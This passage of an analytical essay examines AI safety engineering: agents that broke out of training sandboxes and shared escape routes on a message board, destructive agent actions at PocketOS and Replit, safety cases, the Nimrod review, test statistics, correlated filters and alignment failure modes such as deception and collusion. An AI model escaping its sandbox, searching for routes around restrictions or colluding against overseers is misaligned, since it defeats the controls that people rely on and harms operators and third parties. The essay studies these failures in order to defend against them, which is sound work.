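One reading of these events is that people made ordinary mistakes with ordinary remedies. The PocketOS token had too many permissions. In July the agents used the service of another cloud company, Modal. Its technology chief says a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach and had run the test without the protections it gives its customers. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

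OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence because the company had since improved the monitoring by studying this incident.

The other reading is that a capable system will keep searching for any route to its goal, so closing one route mostly sends it to another. The best evidence is that on July 8 the repaired service kept agents off the internet for less than a day. The agent in September likewise tried something else after its first attempts failed. This behavior did not require hostility. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

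The tasks the agents discussed in July also fit this reading. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to appear there than a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

Agents looked for outside help mostly when the intended route was blocked or didn't exist. Adding restrictions can make more tasks impossible and so give agents more reason to look for it.

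A simple model shows when closing routes works. Suppose that k routes are open, that each agent has a probability g of finding and using any given one, and that n agents share whatever they find. The probability that they get out is

$$1 - (1-g)^{kn}$$

The table shows what happens when engineers close nine of ten routes, with invented values for g and n:

| | Ten routes open | One route open |
|---|---|---|
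| One agent, g = 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 1,000 agents, g = 1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 agents, g = 0.01% | 63% | 9.5% |

The repairs remove about nine-tenths of the risk for one agent, as the first reading predicts, but almost none of it for a thousand agents that share their discoveries. The risk formula does not capture this difference because it assumes the failure modes are separate. That assumption held for the Therac-25 because nobody at a clinic was looking for a way to overdose a patient, so fixing one fault did not make the others more likely to occur.

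The bottom row assumes that training and other safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to find and use a route, in which case closing routes matters again. The two readings are compatible. PocketOS fits the first well, since one agent used one token that should not have been there. The July breach fits the second better, although OpenAI's ordinary mistakes made it worse. In a case like that, patching known gaps is still worthwhile, but engineers cannot rely on it unless they also reduce the agents' tendency to search for routes.

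Permitted lists do not guarantee safety either. In July the sandbox already followed the principle of permitting only what was necessary, with a single entry for the package service, but that entry allowed much more than its name suggested. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned of this risk in another of their principles, which is to minimise shared mechanisms because each is a potential path for information between users. They also observed that nobody can reliably estimate how long it will take to find a mistake in a system's defences. An agent that works day and night can search with less human effort, which makes any such estimate even less reliable.

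### What limits cost

Removing a permission from an agent also stops it from doing work that needs that permission. OpenAI connected its sandboxes to the package service because some tasks require extra software. It says its safety work after the breach came at significant cost and delayed its research.

Separating the databases also made work harder for Replit's customers. In a forum thread called *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one customer accepted the reasons for the change but found the separation annoying and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would undo the protection. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 could not see how to make a routine change to a field that already contained live data. Saltzer and Schroeder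 listed ease of use among their principles because people apply a protection correctly only if it is convenient.

Asking a person to approve each action keeps more of the agent's abilities, but it takes time and attention. If an agent issues 200 commands and someone spends 10 seconds on each, checking takes over half an hour. People who approve nearly everything may also stop reading the requests, as Therac-25 operators stopped reading error messages and just pressed P to clear them.

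Railway's 48-hour delay restricts the agent much less. The agent can still delete things, but the owner has two days to notice, which reduces the severity of a deletion but not its probability. Like an interlock, the delay works whatever led to the command. But it helps only with harm that somebody can reverse, such as a deleted database. If an agent has already copied or posted private data, the company can't undo the disclosure to outsiders who have seen it.

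## Safety cases: arguing from removed failures to overall safety

Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries normally use a safety case to argue from repairs and tests of particular parts to the claim that a whole system is safe enough to use. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* gives the usual definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given context.

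A safety case for a hospital drip pump might have these parts:

- **Claim:** The pump is acceptably safe for giving blood-pressure drugs to adults in intensive care.
- **Context:** A nurse is always close enough to hear the alarm, and the pump holds a list of drugs with the normal range of rates for each.
- **Argument:** The pump can harm a patient by delivering too much of the drug or too little. A separate circuit blocks any rate outside the drug's range and sounds the alarm, whatever the software does, and a nurse then takes over.
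- **Evidence:** Engineers made the software request a wrong rate 500 times, and the circuit blocked it every time.

If the hospital moves the pump to a ward where one nurse looks after thirty patients at night, the evidence is the same but the argument no longer holds. Writing the argument down also makes gaps easier to find. For example, the 500 tests show that the circuit enforces the range, but not that a nurse will select the right drug.

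According to the Health Foundation, the core of a safety case typically has to show that its authors have identified all the risks, controlled them and arranged to monitor the controls. No method of analysis can guarantee that all the risks have been identified, so every safety case leaves some unlisted risk, the U in the risk formula.

### The Nimrod review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and the UK government published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The most likely source was an overflow during mid-air refuelling.

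BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, in which Haddon-Cave writes that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. These included the fire hazard, H73, which the project team later rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

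In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the handover took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the planes had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

H73 was therefore on the list of hazards, but nobody had properly assessed how likely or severe it was. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, so the planes had flown without it for roughly the first two-thirds of those years. Since then they had aged, and the air force had begun to use them more heavily. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a warning.

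Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this conclusion as support for safety cases, provided people use them effectively. The conclusion may show only that somebody needed to look carefully at a hot pipe next to fuel, which a good engineer could have done without a safety case. But the safety case gave several organisations a reason to look, and some of them were paid to do so.

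Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". In his experience, people writing safety cases argued that a system was safe instead of asking why hazards might make it unsafe, and so reached the answer they started with. UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists the new name among the four of his 84 recommendations that the government rejected.

### Starting from doubts

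John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, proposed a method that addresses this problem more directly than a change of name does. In eliminative argumentation, people arguing for a claim list the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. They try to eliminate each one, and confidence in the claim grows as they succeed.

The claim that a lamp will light when somebody presses the switch would be false if the bulb had burned out, the power was off, or the switch was not connected to the lamp. Other defeaters concern the evidence. For example, the meter used to check the bulb may have been broken. A third kind concerns the reasoning, since something else might keep the lamp dark even if the bulb, the power and the wiring are all fine.

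Goodenough and his colleagues write the result as a pair of numbers, so 2|3 means that two of three doubts have been eliminated. They do not treat this as a probability of two-thirds, because one doubt can matter far more than another. Such an argument for the Nimrod, if written honestly, would have shown H73 as a remaining doubt.

The third kind of defeater is the hardest to eliminate, because it includes the possibility that the list is incomplete. Suppose that each of n listed doubts has a probability $p_i$ of being a real problem, that there is a probability u of a problem nobody has listed, and that all of these are independent. Then

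$$P(\text{no problem}) = (1-u)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of ten listed doubts has a 5 percent chance of being a real problem, and u, the chance of a problem not on the list, is 10 percent, the probability that the system has no problem is about 54 percent. Eliminating all ten doubts raises it to 90 percent, and no further work on the list can raise it higher. If u is 40 percent, the same work raises the probability from 36 to 60 percent. The score is 10|10 in both cases, so it does not show how much confidence in the system is justified.

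There is a rough way to estimate how many doubts are missing. Ask two reviewers to write separate lists. If one lists 20 doubts, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both, then the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's doubts. If that reviewer also found half of all the doubts there are, the total is about

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The two lists contain 25 different doubts, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same doubts and miss the same ones. A pilot and a mechanic would be better reviewers for this purpose than two consultants from the same firm.

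### What clean tests can show

Testing can reveal a problem that nobody has put on a list. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the upper bound is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

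By a statistical rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper bound on a failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests run without a failure. After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, the bound for a chat model is 300 failures per million conversations. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would allow up to 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure.

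The rule works whatever the cause of the failures. At Yakima, a one-byte counter made the Therac-25 skip its turntable check on one pass in 256. If testers had given the command on about 770 random passes and measured the beam each time, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing the machine misfire, even if they didn't suspect the counter.

However, the rule rests on two assumptions. One is that the tests resemble actual use. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an extreme example of what happens otherwise. A program receives 1 kilobyte at a time, so it has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input does so is then

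$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

A billion random tests a second until the end of the universe would not find any of the bad inputs, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. An AI agent searching for a way around an obstacle can also find one, because the search makes rare situations common.

The second assumption is that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. A tester who watches only for crashes will count it as a success whenever `safe_div` silently returns zero. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o closely resembled real use, but it measured only whether people liked the answers. Testing can therefore catch a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, but only if somebody checks for the kind of harm it does.

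Even when both assumptions hold, testing cannot establish very low failure rates. In a 1993 paper on software that needs ultrahigh dependability, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered the requirement that a critical flight computer fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a computer meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running at once.

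They also worked out what a clean record predicts. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of running for another ten. Greater confidence requires another kind of evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that proofs or good development methods could supply enough of it for the failure rates regulators wanted.

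### Layers that fail together

Another way to reach a low failure rate is to combine several imperfect protections. Suppose two filters screen a chat model's answers, and each misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. The probability that both miss a given answer is

$$P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

If the filters fail independently, together they miss 1 percent of 1 percent, or 0.01 percent. If they miss exactly the same answers, together they miss 1 percent, and the second filter adds nothing.

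Real filters are likely to be somewhere in between, and they can be surprisingly close to the bad end. Suppose 1 harmful answer in 100 is hard to recognise, perhaps because it is in a rare language. Each filter misses 90 percent of the hard ones and 0.1 percent of the rest, so its overall miss rate is still about 1 percent. Even if the two filters never influence each other, together they miss

$$0.01 \times 0.9^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.81\%$$

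That is 81 times the figure for independent filters. Testing each filter separately would not reveal this, so engineers have to test both filters on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this problem affects alignment techniques, which are methods of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would fail together once in 10 billion times if independent, but 10 percent of the time if perfectly correlated. They then compare seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

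- **Cost:** The technique makes AI so expensive or so much less capable that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** Early in training, a model begins to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** Narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, as in the experiment with insecure code.
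- **Evaluation:** Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- **Generalisation:** Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate answers, and training favours those they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| AI feedback: an AI rates the answers by written principles | All except cost |
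| Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | All except cost |
| Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering: researchers adjust a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI: a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
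| Iterated amplification: a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so a developer who combines them may gain little. Adding representation engineering would leave deception and generalisation uncovered. Adding debate as well would cover deception and leave only generalisation, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or is compatible with the other techniques.

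Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable. In their discussion, they say that iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and collusion, and that high capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail in it. Two techniques that can both fail against deceptive models might fail against different ones. A shared weakness in the table is therefore a reason to test two techniques together, but it doesn't show that the second one is useless.

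### Arguments with few assumptions

In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of defending a system. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines attacks and blocks each one. Someone with the full "security mindset" looks for assumptions that might be wrong and redesigns the system so that its safety no longer depends on them.

His example is a computer that stores its users' passwords in a file. A paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key, then encrypts the key. Even seven hidden keys might add little, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly can probably read all of them. It is better to store only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals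 the file still can't log in, unless a password is weak enough to guess.

The hashed system still needs protection against people reading the disk, but it no longer depends entirely on it. *Security Mindset* sums up the lesson as a preference for positive arguments that rest on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain. If an argument needs 20 independent assumptions and each is 95 percent certain, the chance that all of them hold is

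$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

With three assumptions at 99 percent each, it is 97 percent.

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky describes an elaborate defence that fails to protect a password. A builder proves mathematically that a program performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right password and otherwise replies only "Nope", then locks the computer in a fortress. But the program compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can therefore find the password letter by letter by timing the replies. If it has 20 lower-case letters, there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords, but the attacker needs at most 20 × 26 = 520 different guesses, repeated often enough to average out network delays.

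The proof was correct but did not cover timing. Hashing the password and limiting guesses would both have made the attack harder, even if the builder had never heard of timing attacks. The practical advantage of removing an assumption is that it can also protect against attacks nobody has listed.

The Therac-25's turntable interlock supports a short safety argument. If the sensor reports the position correctly and the circuit can stop the beam, the machine cannot fire with the turntable in the wrong place. An argument based only on software repairs would also have required the assumption that no other bug could cause the same failure.

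A short argument can still be bad. Yudkowsky notes that two true assumptions are better than one false one. OpenAI's safety case for its September 20 training run relied mainly on two assumptions, and neither was certain enough.

For very capable AI, he wants the main assumption to be that the system does not want to hurt people, with barriers only as a backup. He proposes asking whether an AI would still do no harm if it knew everything and could do anything. His main assumption would be an excellent one to rely on if anyone could verify it, but no test of a trained model comes close, since testers can only observe the model while its knowledge and power are limited.

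### What high-reliability engineering presupposes

AI developers who can't argue from removed failures to overall safety might borrow methods from engineers whose products have to work the first time. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that ignoring other fields' safety practices was one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. He later suggested that developers write hundreds of pages specifying what an AI should do in each area of use.

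Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* by drawing on his time as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says their methods assume that engineers know exactly what the product should do and what conditions it will face, and understand how it works well enough to predict its performance. The engineers then test the product and compare the measurements with their predictions. Passing a test is not enough, because a measurement that differs from the prediction may reveal something the engineers left out.

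Under the 3/n rule, a test with no failures only sets an upper limit by itself on the failure rate in the tested conditions. A test that confirms a detailed prediction also supports the theory behind it, which engineers can then apply to conditions they could not test. For example, the sensor worked on its first trip to the sun, although nobody could rehearse the trip.

Byrnes argues that none of this is available for an artificial general intelligence that could, for example, found and run a company. Nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a specification for cloud computing in 1994, because the business did not exist yet. An AI is valuable in such a role because nobody can specify in advance what it should do.

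One objection is that developers need only specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that an AI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while for one that follows their spirit, "Don't do bad things" works as well as 300 pages. The second claim seems overstated. People disagree about what is bad, so even a well-meaning employee benefits from written rules that show which view the company has taken. But his main point still holds, because nobody knows how to ensure that an AI follows either kind of rule with the reliability of a missile guidance system.

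Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can fix problems as they appear. Byrnes replies that some steps are different in kind from earlier ones. Testing a nuclear bomb a tenth of the size wouldn't show whether a large one might ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, testers can watch an AI in a sandbox, but they cannot safely test a world in which millions of AIs have the opportunity to seize power.

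A commenter suggested a more modest goal, such as making a single answer from a language model safe against certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may still fail on its first drive in cold rain. Another commenter observed that a company will run a data centre full of AIs, so a few bad ones need not be disastrous if the others can check them. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts this way, but the parts must fail independently, and copies of one model will tend to fail on the same cases.

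Byrnes still calls these methods the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a new situation, and he blames AI companies for building systems that nobody knows how to apply them to.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has researched them since 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

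Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI researchers write safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write one when a model is ready for release, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the case.

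They also criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Under the 3/n rule it could not be sufficient, because no number of tests without a failure reduces the bound to zero.

An AI safety case that covered the whole of development would be better, but it might still be much weaker than one for an aircraft engine. This is because an engineer can calculate how much more stress a thicker turbine blade will bear, while a developer often cannot predict how a change in training data will affect a model, as emergent misalignment shows. Some early decisions still give useful evidence. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's training to limit its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that never learned something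 is less likely to reveal it than one that has only learned to refuse.

They also respond to a critic who believes that safety cases harm people's thinking and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In their view, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod safety case gives both sides some support. The people who prepared it produced paperwork instead of evidence, as the critic would expect, but they also ignored nearly everything that safety engineers recommend.

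QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading BAE's reports. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues address that problem in an August 2026 proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but is no longer reliable evidence, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent case that nobody involved understands.

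They would have whoever decides on a release write a short argument that their own understanding is sufficient. It would cover the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision and how the company has framed that decision. For each, the person would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The person would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. At the Nimrod handover, even a simple question such as which hazards were still open might have shown that the people signing off the work did not know.

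The evidence for this method is still thin. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They report that the exercise led them to improve both the system's design and the argument for it. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. A manager could pass such a test and still approve a dangerous system, because the argument itself may leave something out. To reduce that risk, the method requires a comparison with outside sources and an explanation of any disagreement.

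The robotics company would also need a safety case for the AI model itself, because its argument depends on how the model behaves. Barrett and colleagues write that frontier developers do not currently make these safety cases available to customers.
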